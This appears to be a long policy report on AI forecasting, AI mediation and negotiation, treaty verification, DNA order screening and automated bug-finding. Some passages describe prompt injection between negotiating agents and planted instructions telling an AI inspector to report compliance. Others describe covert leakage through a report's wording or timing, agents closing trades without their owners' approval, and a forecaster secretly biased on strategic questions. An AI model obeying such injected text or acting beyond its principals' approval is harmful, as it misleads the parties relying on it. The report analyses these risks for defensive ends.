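*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 entries scored −12.08. An agency that buys forecasts therefore cannot assume that an average product performs as well as the best ones.

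In the separate Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, an AI won a season for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The result is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and winning in a large field usually takes some luck.

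Together, the tests suggest that the best systems forecast about as well as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. They are also far cheaper. A superforecaster report costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an answer in ten minutes. An official could afford to ask hundreds of questions about a single plan.

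### Whether people judge better with advice

An accurate forecast helps only if it improves the judgement of the person who receives it. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a trial with 991 participants in which people with an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, made forecasts that were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. This is encouraging, especially as newer models forecast much better. But participants could have improved this much by copying the assistant, so the result does not show that they reasoned better. With today's systems, it would be more useful to compare a person who has AI advice with the AI alone. If the person makes the forecast worse, an agency would do better to use the AI's forecast directly.

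Fact-checking is harder to evaluate than forecasting, because many disputed claims are never settled as clearly as forecasts are. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI fact-checkers could show people which sources to rely on and prevent failures of cooperation caused by misplaced trust.

Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag search results that revealed information from after the cutoff date, then inspected 502 cases by hand. The model had flagged 81, of which only 16 were real leaks, and had missed another 9. It was useful for sorting, since nearly all the unflagged results were clean. But a public fact-checker with the same record would wrongly accuse about four sources for every one it caught, and would soon lose people's trust.

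### Why existential risks are harder to forecast

Existential catastrophes are rare and unprecedented, so forecasts of them are almost impossible to check. Suppose a system gives a 1 per cent chance to each of many independent dangers, and none of them happens. If 1 per cent were right, the chance of seeing no event in n questions would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. Rejecting the 1 per cent rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level would therefore take about 300 resolved questions without an event, or three centuries at one question a year. Rejecting a rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 questions. Even these numbers are too low for real questions, which are not independent, since one international crisis can raise the risk of war in many places at once.

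The Brier score has the same weakness. If the true risk is 1 per cent, a forecaster who answers 0.1 per cent has an expected score only 0.000081 worse than one who answers correctly. On the original ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters scored 0.1110. That difference is about 40 times as large, and it was not statistically significant. Yet a government might spend ten times as much on a danger of 1 per cent as on one of 0.1 per cent. On extinction questions, a forecaster who always answers zero will get a perfect score on every question that is scored, because nobody would be alive to score a wrong answer.

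Decision-makers also need to know what would happen if they acted, and AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasting questions may do less well on these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half of all years are tense, with a 10 per cent risk of war, and the rest are calm, with a 1 per cent risk. A treaty halves the risk in either kind of year, but governments sign one in 80 per cent of tense years and only 10 per cent of calm ones. War then follows in 4.5 per cent of years with a treaty and 2.6 per cent of years without. An official who saw only those two figures would wrongly conclude that treaties make war more likely, because the figures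 don't show that most treaties are signed in tense years.

A system could correct for this by making separate forecasts for tense and calm years, and for any other conditions that matter. People would find it tedious to work through hundreds of these branches, but an AI system can do it easily. Researchers can't rerun history to check the answer, so the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Skill in a game may not transfer to diplomacy, but this method at least shows whether a system can distinguish causes from coincidences.

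Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record than most. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One possible reason is that good forecasters start from historical base rates and adjust them slightly, which fails when a field is changing much faster than before. Another is that these misses amount to a single error, because different AI abilities tend to improve together. The two explanations call for different corrections, and a few years of data are not enough to show which is right. Asking an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress did not help, because it raised its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences.

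It takes a long time to test how well humans or AI systems forecast long-term questions. The Metaculus Cup runs for about four months, and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to have a multi-year track record.

A more promising use is to forecast the smaller events that would come before a catastrophe, such as whether an outbreak will spread beyond its first cluster. The summer cup included a question like this about hantavirus infections. These events happen often enough for a system to build a track record, and they matter to officials in their own right. Multiplying such forecasts into an overall probability of catastrophe is much less reliable. If the estimates for four steps are each too low by a factor of 1.5, the overall probability is too low by a factor of about five.

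### When a forecast is useful

A forecast has practical value only if it could change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 3 per cent. Raising the estimate from 1 to 2 per cent would not change the decision, but raising it to 5 per cent would. With existential risks, the loss is so large that the threshold may be a small fraction of 1 per cent, where nobody can verify the forecast. An AI system may then help more by finding a cheaper precaution, or an early sign that should trigger one, than by refining the probability. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, suggests that using forecasts well may now be harder than producing them.

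Rivals would also have to trust the same forecast before it could help them cooperate. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI systems with strong general track records could bring different parties' expectations closer together. For example, two governments might both slow down a dangerous programme if they believed the same estimate of the chance of an accident. But a builder could make a system accurate on a thousand ordinary questions and biased on the few that matter strategically, and its track record would not reveal this. Each government could instead run its own system on shared evidence and compare the answers.

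Competition may make such sharing unattractive. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen said he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems.

Institutions have so far adopted these systems more slowly than investors. The same co-founder said that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers because they can act on a profitable forecast at once. Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government, but a ministry faces more obstacles than a fund. It may have to justify its decision in public, and a published forecast can itself change the outcome. Astral Codex Ten expects people who work on AI safety to be easier to convince than politicians, and suggests using forecasts in grants and AI policy first. Grants would make a good trial because funders could get forecasts of which projects will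 meet their goals and check them within a year or two.

### Overreliance and loss of skill

People who receive good advice may stop checking it. Mitchell and colleagues warn about misplaced trust in systems that are usually right, and the warning applies strongly to forecasting. If a system has a good record on elections and share prices, officials may see little reason to doubt its answer about an engineered pathogen, even though that record is much weaker evidence there. AI systems can also argue persuasively, so a written explanation may increase trust in a wrong answer.

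Even very good forecasters rely on numbers they are shown. The superforecasters on ForecastBench saw market prices, and Dominus quotes one who wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". As a group they still appear to have improved on the prices, so seeing a number first doesn't necessarily ruin a person's judgement.

Good Judgment gives an example of the value of independent forecasts. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, investors swung towards the view that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their estimates and were right. In a *Financial Times* test on similar decisions, an AI system relied heavily on market prices and was only as accurate as they were. An official who followed such a system in 2023 would probably have repeated the market's mistake. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion and chose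 the example itself, but the example shows how one error can spread to everyone who uses the same source.

Suppose an AI system misses 5 per cent of real threats and an analyst working alone misses 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, and the agency investigates whenever either raises an alarm, it misses 1 per cent. If the analyst always accepts the system's answer, the agency misses 5 per cent, so employing the analyst adds no protection.

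People may lose their forecasting skill as well as their independence. Forecasters learn by making predictions and seeing how they turn out, and cheap AI forecasts take away both the practice and the jobs. FutureSearch's co-founder told Hürriyet Daily News that the company's own superforecaster knows "he's not secure in his job". ForecastBench and Metaculus test forecasters rather than the officials who use the forecasts, so their results do not measure how quickly an agency's staff would lose the ability to notice a bad forecast.

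Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work, and a forecaster at Mantic treats the company's AI as another professional whose view he weighs against his own. Either arrangement protects against errors only if the person does some independent work. An agency could require analysts to record an estimate before they see the AI's, and score the analyst's estimate, the AI's and the combined one separately. It could also have staff answer some questions without AI, to keep them in practice and to measure whether their skill is declining. These steps take time, so they make most sense for the few forecasts that could lead to drastic action.

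### How much autonomy forecasting needs

Forecasting works better when the system has some freedom in its research. In Alur and colleagues' tests on ForecastBench, the Brier score improved from 0.1230 without search to 0.1174 when the researchers fixed the search procedure in advance, and to 0.1140 when the model chose each search based on the results of the last. A system that chooses its own searches is a multi-step agent on Mitchell and colleagues' scale while it gathers evidence. But it needs very few affordances. It can read documents and return a probability, and people decide how to act on the forecast, so in its effect on the world it remains a tool.

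An AI forecaster needs limits even on the few tools it has. Its search queries can reveal to an outside company what a government is worried about, and someone can publish false articles to mislead it. An agency could have the forecaster use only a private collection of documents for sensitive questions, and could log every query. The agency has little reason to let it send messages, spend money or carry out a response, since none of these would make its forecasts more accurate.

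## Helping rivals to reach and verify agreements

Two governments can accept the same forecast of a danger and still fail to act on it together. They may not find terms that suit them both, or may be unwilling to reveal private facts on which a good deal depends, such as how many missiles they would give up. Or they may like the terms but expect the other side to cheat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose AI tools for each obstacle: automated negotiation to find terms, confidential processing to protect private information, and automated verification to catch cheating. Researchers have tested AI mediation and negotiation far more than confidential processing or automated verification.

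### The Habermas Machine

A mediator can hear each party privately and then propose a text that all of them might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI system to do this. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works in five steps:

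1. About five participants each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, which combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in an election and returns the leading drafts. The participants rank these themselves, and the same counting rule picks a winner.
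5. The participants privately criticise the winner. The system uses their critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants vote again.

The counting rule favours compromise. Suppose two people prefer draft A to B to C, two prefer C to B to A, and the fifth prefers B to A to C. If only first choices counted, B would come last with one vote. The Schulze method, a rule that suits the system, compares the drafts in pairs. B beats both A and C by three to two, so B wins. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, explains that adding up the strength of people's feelings would reward them for exaggerating. Rankings reduce that temptation, which would matter a great deal among rivals.

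Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

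The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views does not explain the change. But views converged similarly when groups preferred a human mediator's statement, which suggests that private mediation works whoever does it. The machine's clearest advantage may be that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person takes several minutes.

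Mediation gave weight to minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average, and their opinions received 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent after the critiques.

In spring 2023, 200 people representative of the British population used the system to discuss nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change, so the method may have the least effect where positions are most entrenched.

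The machine does not check facts, so misinformed opinions can produce a misinformed statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that the machine's aim of optimising for consensus may conflict with free deliberation. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

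### From discussion to bargaining

Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. Citizens discussing the voting age have little to lose by endorsing a statement, but a government in arms talks has reasons to hide its position, as does an AI company discussing a slowdown with a competitor. Either can walk away, and a text that everyone endorses is of little use to them if a rival ignores it. According to the follow-up essay, mediation without direct contact also may not build trust and empathy, which can be the main purpose of conflict resolution.

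Later experiments come somewhat closer to real conflict. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes 164 staged disputes in which a human seller argued with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some an untrained human one and some none. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages, which a language model rated from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator stepped in. It did not fall significantly with a human mediator. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, against 7 per cent for the humans. Yet 47 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator ended without a deal, compared with 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. These differences could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that the AI helped people to agree.

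AI can also help before the parties meet. In two studies with 38 and 22 participants, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested a system that prepares people for mediation. The studies relied on what participants reported immediately afterwards and did not follow them into a joint session.

Vaintrob suggests giving each party an AI delegate that knows its priorities and what it is willing to disclose. The delegates would try a huge number of proposals on each other and bring the best one back to the people they represent. A treaty with ten open issues and three options for each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible versions. Diplomats can discuss only a few of these, so they may miss one that everybody would prefer. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention limits even AI-mediated deliberation, because participants must keep reading, writing and returning to the discussion.

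AI delegates already reach deals easily in simple settings. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract. The buyer knew what demand was likely to be and the seller did not. The agents agreed in 98.9 per cent of cases and captured 95.4 per cent of the available value, before subtracting the cost of delay. But they took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and that delay would cost 21 to 34 per cent of the value if waiting were expensive.

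A high rate of agreement can hide bad agreements. The weakest models in this experiment accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A company can prevent such losses with code that calculates the profit before anyone signs, but a government has no formula for the value of a treaty, so it would need people to examine the terms.

A state whose AI delegate is weaker than its rival's could also end up with a worse treaty. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded 69 employees' belongings without asking them to approve any deal. The stronger of two models sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, yet people with the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair. This was a small trial among volunteers from one company, but a state with a weaker delegate might also fail to notice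 its losses. Choosing the most capable model might not protect it either. In Liang and Xu's tests, the strongest model from the Chinese company Alibaba was the weakest seller against other companies' models.

How people instruct their delegates may matter too. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that used the same model. In about 120,000 negotiations, warm agents reached more deals, while dominant agents took a larger share of the deals they reached. Aggressive instructions made no significant difference in Anthropic's trial, but the trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Some agents in the competition used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the model receiving it obeys them. A state's delegate would have to read its rival's messages,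 so it would be exposed to this attack throughout the talks.

Rivals usually have to deal with each other again. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness, whereas software designed to maximise its gains had many offers rejected. It recommends that people review final decisions, since a profitable deal can still damage a relationship.

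### Agreement without disclosure

Hale and Gratch let their mediators see how much each party cared about each issue. Rival states would not normally share this information, because a government that admits it would accept deep cuts in its arsenal weakens its position if the talks fail.

Vaintrob proposes a system, trusted by both sides, that reads their secrets, releases only a result they have agreed on, and then returns to the state it was in before it read them. Her interviewer compared the problem to selling a news story. The buyer will not pay without knowing the story, but has no reason to pay once the seller has told it. A trusted system could read the story, advise the buyer on a price, and then forget the story.

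For an arms treaty, such a system might work as follows:

1. The two governments agree on a question, such as whether any common limit below 800 missiles would be acceptable to both.
2. Each government tests the system and checks that the machine has no outside connection.
3. Each enters its private limit.
4. The system answers only yes or no, and both governments check that it has erased the data.

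Even these short answers can reveal too much. A yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions would identify one number out of 1,024. The governments would have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

Parties may still lie to a system that keeps their information confidential. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept as little as 60. A system that splits the difference sets the price at 80. If the buyer claims a maximum of 70, the price falls to 65. But if the seller also claims a minimum of 90, there is no overlap, and both lose a deal that would have benefited them. Confidential processing is therefore more reliable for facts that the system can check, such as an inventory of equipment, than for what a party says it would accept.

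### Detecting violations

Whether a party keeps an agreement depends partly on its chance of getting away with cheating. Let d be the chance of detection, p the penalty and g the gain from undetected cheating. If a detected cheater pays the penalty and gains nothing, cheating has an expected cost of d·p and an expected gain of (1 − d)·g. A party that cares only about these amounts complies if

d·p ≥ (1 − d)·g, or equivalently d ≥ g/(g + p).

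With g = 1 and p = 3, the chance of detection must be at least 25 per cent. If cheating would bring a decisive military lead, so that g = 9, the chance must be at least 75 per cent. This could make an agreement on advanced AI hard to protect, since a party that secretly moved ahead might expect an enormous gain.

Repeated inspections improve the chance of catching a violation. If each monthly inspection has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, three have a combined chance of 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent. But the third inspection must come before the cheater has gained what it wanted.

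False alarms make compliance less attractive, because an honest party may be penalised anyway. If the chance of a false alarm is f, the condition becomes d ≥ (g + f·p)/(g + p). In the first example, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent raises the required chance of detection from 25 to 32.5 per cent.

AI could raise d by examining more evidence than human inspectors have time for. A system might compare satellite images, shipping records and electricity use across thousands of sites and send inspectors to the most suspicious ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest using AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak sensitive information. The parties could erase an AI inspector's memory after it reported on a weapons factory, while a human inspector would remember what was there.

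Vaintrob applies the idea to computing power. Suppose two states ban a dangerous use of AI. One runs a large data centre for secret but permitted work and wants to prove that it is keeping to the ban. The other supplies an AI inspector that it trusts. The inspector reads the centre's records, reports only whether the banned activity took place, and then loses its memory of the records.

The host may still fear that the inspector can smuggle out secrets in the wording or timing of its report. The other state may fear that the host has altered the records, moved the banned work to another building, or hidden instructions for the inspector in a document, telling it to report that all is well. The prompt injections in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition show that people will try this last kind of attack when it helps them win. Limiting the inspector to a yes-or-no report at a fixed time would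 reduce the host's worry. The other state would need evidence that the host does not control, such as independent measurements of the site's electricity use.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe what an AI inspector could do but report no trial of one. The negotiation experiments help little because they test whether agents can reach a deal, not whether anyone keeps it. Participants in Anthropic's trial did hand over the goods, but they were colleagues who met in person. In a more useful test, one team would hide violations in realistic data-centre records while another team's system searched for them. This would yield estimates of d and f, which governments would need before relying on such a system.

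### How coordination tools could do harm

An agreement can benefit its parties and harm everyone else, which is why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry about small cliques. A conspiracy normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. AI delegates could work out how the members share power, monitoring could expose disloyal members, and confidential processing could hide the arrangement. One response is to give legislatures and opposition parties the same tools as governments, and to publish the final terms of agreements even when the talks are private. These measures would restrain public institutions more than a clique that ignored them.

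Tools that make promises binding also make threats credible. Suppose two states dispute a sea route. If both stay flexible, they compromise and each gets 2. If only one irrevocably commits to fighting, it gets 3 and the other backs down and gets 1. If both commit, they go to war and each gets −100. Let q be the chance that the rival commits. Committing has an expected value of 3(1 − q) − 100q, and staying flexible has an expected value of 2(1 − q) + q. Committing is better only if q is below 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

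A cautious state would stay flexible, but a state that believes its AI lets it commit before its rival can react may think q is close to zero. If the rival believes the same about its own AI, both race to commit, and the result is war. A commitment tool could guard against this by accepting only promises that every affected party has signed, which would allow treaties but not threats. A state that built its own tool could leave this rule out, so states would need to agree to use it.

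Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that humanity could lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them well. For instance, today's governments might permanently divide the resources of space and have AI systems enforce the division against all later governments. An expiry date would let people correct a mistake, but it would also weaken the commitment. If a weapons ban expires after ten years, a party may spend the ninth year preparing to build the weapons. Renewable terms therefore suit agreements that may prove unwise, while a ban on something clearly catastrophic may justify a longer commitment.

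### Where advice ends and enforcement begins

The Habermas Machine needs very little autonomy because participants choose among its drafts. Vaintrob's delegates would explore proposals alone, but people would still accept or reject the result. In Anthropic's trial, people did not make that final decision. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and Anthropic says the trial does not reflect how people should deploy agents. An agent that signed a treaty this way could make a much more harmful mistake.

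In verification, the equivalent boundary is between reporting a violation and punishing it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions, for example by cutting off a violator's supply of chips. This would make punishment more certain, because governments may hesitate to punish an ally or a powerful trading partner. If a potential cheater expects only half the agreed penalty, p in the earlier example falls from 3 to 1.5, and the required chance of detection rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

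As with the outbreak-warning system, the drawback is that nobody checks a false alarm before it does harm. An enforcement system that checks 100 data centres every month with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would shut down about 12 lawful ones a year, and each shutdown could look like an attack to the state that owns the centre.

Many violations unfold slowly enough for people to decide how to respond. A secret missile force takes years to build, so a week of human review gives the cheater little extra time. But someone could copy a banned AI model out of a data centre within hours, which makes a stronger case for an automatic response. Even then, the system could temporarily block the transfer and let people decide on any lasting penalty.

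## Screening for pathogens and finding software flaws

DNA suppliers already use software to check orders for parts of a pathogen, and software companies use AI models to search programs for flaws that an attacker could use. In both fields, people still have to confirm the findings and act on them, and they can do so only at a limited rate.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. Most orders serve medicine, diagnostics or industry. But *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains that someone could also build a pathogen from ordered DNA without having a sample of the live organism. Suppliers could therefore stop an attack before the pathogen is built.

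*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the usual procedure:

1. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It compares both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes.
2. If the resemblance is above a set threshold, the software flags the order for review.
3. Staff check who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

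The software is a router on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, since it only decides whether an order goes to production or to a human reviewer. The reviewer is necessary because vaccine developers often need DNA from dangerous pathogens, and they can't be distinguished from an attacker by the sequence alone.

The software performs well on ordinary sequences. NIST, the US standards agency, sent the developers of several screening tools a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool flagged more than 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and labelled more than 97 per cent of all sequences correctly. Many of the disagreements came from different definitions of a dangerous sequence.

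Coverage is a bigger weakness, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not check. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that nearly all of the 38 companies they tested were willing to supply DNA that could be seriously misused. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the industry's screening consortium called the test misleading, because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If so, the test mainly shows how far suppliers trust well-known customers, and an attacker might try to impersonate one.

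Cost also discourages suppliers from checking their customers. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for checking buyers of gene-length DNA. The amount is small, but a supplier that skips the check can charge less. Laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines. James Diggans, who worked on the study described next, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 US executive order encourages makers of these machines to screen their customers too.

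### A test with AI-designed proteins

Screening by resemblance can miss a dangerous protein that does not look like any known one. AI protein-design programs might produce such proteins, so *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing software would catch them. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team generated about 76,000 designs on a computer for 72 harmful proteins, including ricin, botulinum toxin and some that help viruses infect people. The team then ran the designs through four screening tools.

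The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their natural form but missed thousands of the redesigned versions, and some tools did much worse than others. The developers updated their software during the project. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the updated tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

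The remaining 3 per cent passed undetected. The 97 per cent figure also excludes designs that computer predictions rated less likely to work. If those predictions were wrong, some of the excluded designs could be dangerous, and some of the 3 per cent could be harmless. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design programs tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the updated software.

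The team then tested whether the tools could also recognise short pieces of the redesigned genes. A 2024 US framework calls for screening pieces 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA) long, and recommends screening pieces of 50 from October 2026. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that two of the four tools worked well on pieces as short as about 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the other two, one missed many dangerous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

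This follow-up was easier than it may appear, because it used only designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. It therefore provides little information about the designs that escaped in the original study. Even so, the tools' scores at 50 nucleotides ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 means every label is right and random labels score about zero.

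All the tools become less reliable as designs diverge from the natural protein, so better design programs could make the current software useless. *Beyond sequence similarity* therefore argues for software that predicts what a sequence does. Wittmann and colleagues agree, but report that no such system is ready for use and do not know whether anyone can predict the function of a very short sequence. A supplier may also have to look at a customer's other orders.

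### About 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous order

As in the outbreak-warning example, most alarms are false when the danger is rare. Suppose suppliers receive one million orders, of which ten are dangerous. Suppose also that the software catches 97 per cent of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

- True alerts: 0.97 × 10 = 9.7, or about 10.
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000.

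Only about one flagged order in 1,000 is dangerous. If the software refused every flagged order, it would turn away roughly 1,000 legitimate customers for each attacker, so a person has to review them. At half an hour each, 10,000 flagged orders take 5,000 hours to review, which is about a year's full-time work for three people.

The quality of this review matters as much as the quality of the software. If the software catches 97 per cent of dangerous orders and reviewers wrongly clear one in ten of those, the whole process catches 87 per cent. Improving the software to 99 per cent would raise that to 89 per cent, while halving the reviewers' error rate instead would raise it to 92 per cent. But reviewers who clear a thousand harmless orders in a row may stop looking closely, and many will never see a real attack. A supplier could keep them alert by slipping in test orders and recording how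 many they catch.

An independent check between the software and the full review would help a great deal. Suppose an AI system looks up each flagged customer's institution and publications, clears 99 per cent of the legitimate customers, and passes 95 per cent of the attackers on to a person. The reviewers then see about 100 false alerts and 9 true ones, few enough that they could spend hours on each. The system can remain a tool because it only needs to read and report. However, an attacker who invents a convincing institution might deceive both the system and the reviewer.

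Suppliers also get more alerts when they define danger more broadly. In one data set, *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* found that also flagging dangerous sequences not on the official list of controlled pathogens multiplied the number of flags by 4.5. At that ratio, reviewers in the example would face about 45,000 alerts. A broader definition may catch attacks that the official list would miss, but only if the supplier pays for the extra review.

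### Finding an outbreak in sewage or among travellers

Screening can't stop a natural pandemic or an attack that gets past the suppliers, so a second defence has to detect the disease itself. With many viruses, infected people shed viral genetic material into sewage, whether or not they see a doctor. A targeted test of a sample from a treatment plant can detect a known virus cheaply. Sequencing reads fragments of genetic material from everything in the sample, so it can also reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for.

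Most of the fragments come from harmless microbes. Software compares the fragments with known genomes to sort them, then looks for unfamiliar sequences that become more common from week to week, as they would in a growing outbreak. AI could help recognise distant relatives of known pathogens or signs of genetic engineering. Many harmless sequences also become more common, such as those from plant viruses in seasonal food, so a laboratory has to confirm the signal.

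More sequencing lets software detect an outbreak earlier. If the software needs a certain number of fragments from a virus to recognise it, a laboratory that reads ten times as many fragments can detect an outbreak a tenth of the size. If infections double every three days, that means detecting it about ten days earlier (3 × log₂(10)). Leaving the samples for a week before processing would cancel seven of those days.

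Airport programmes can detect an outbreak that began abroad by testing batches of nasal swabs from volunteer travellers or by sampling the waste from aircraft toilets. If one traveller in 1,000 carries the virus, the chance that 500 swabs include at least one from an infected person is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent. Collecting 500 swabs a day for a week raises the chance to 97 per cent. These figures assume that the test never misses an infection and that infected people volunteer as often as others, so the real chance would be lower.

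Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI-assisted monitoring will detect a threatening virus early enough to contain it. That depends on how fast the virus spreads and whether a health agency can respond. The monitoring software needs little autonomy because it reads data and reports a signal. Harder questions about autonomy arise only if someone lets the signal trigger a quarantine order automatically.

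### From a software flaw to an installed fix

Attackers break into computers by using vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let them do something the program's authors did not intend. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is an exploit, and a corrected piece of the program is a patch. Between a flaw and a safe computer there are five steps:

1. A researcher or an AI system finds a possible flaw.
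2. Someone reproduces it to confirm that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder privately reports it to the program's maintainers, the people who look after the code.
4. The maintainers write, test and release a patch.
5. Everyone who uses the program installs the patch.

By convention, the finder keeps the flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner. Users are protected only once they install the patch, which is often the slowest step. A Red Hat executive told TechTarget (*Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*) that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* put the average at 491 days in health care, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors.

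DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test how much of the work of finding and patching software flaws can be automated. According to *SoK* (2026), teams had to build fully autonomous systems that did both in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs and gave seven systems 54 million lines of code to search.

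DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent), up from 37 per cent at the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43, which is 68 per cent of all the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those found, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 real flaws. All 11 patches were for Java programs and none were for programs in C, in which much of the internet's basic software is written.

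DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scored success as a task, such as proving that a flaw exists or correctly assessing a report. A finished patch cost more. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, though this overstates the cost for a single system because the teams often did the same work. Both figures are low for critical software.

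After the final, DARPA offered the teams further prizes for work on important open-source programs. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

These systems are agents, since they choose what to test, run code and write patches without approval. But they work on copies of a program, where a mistake harms nobody, and maintainers would ordinarily still decide whether to accept a patch. This makes a high degree of autonomy easier to justify than it would be on a hospital's live network.

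### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

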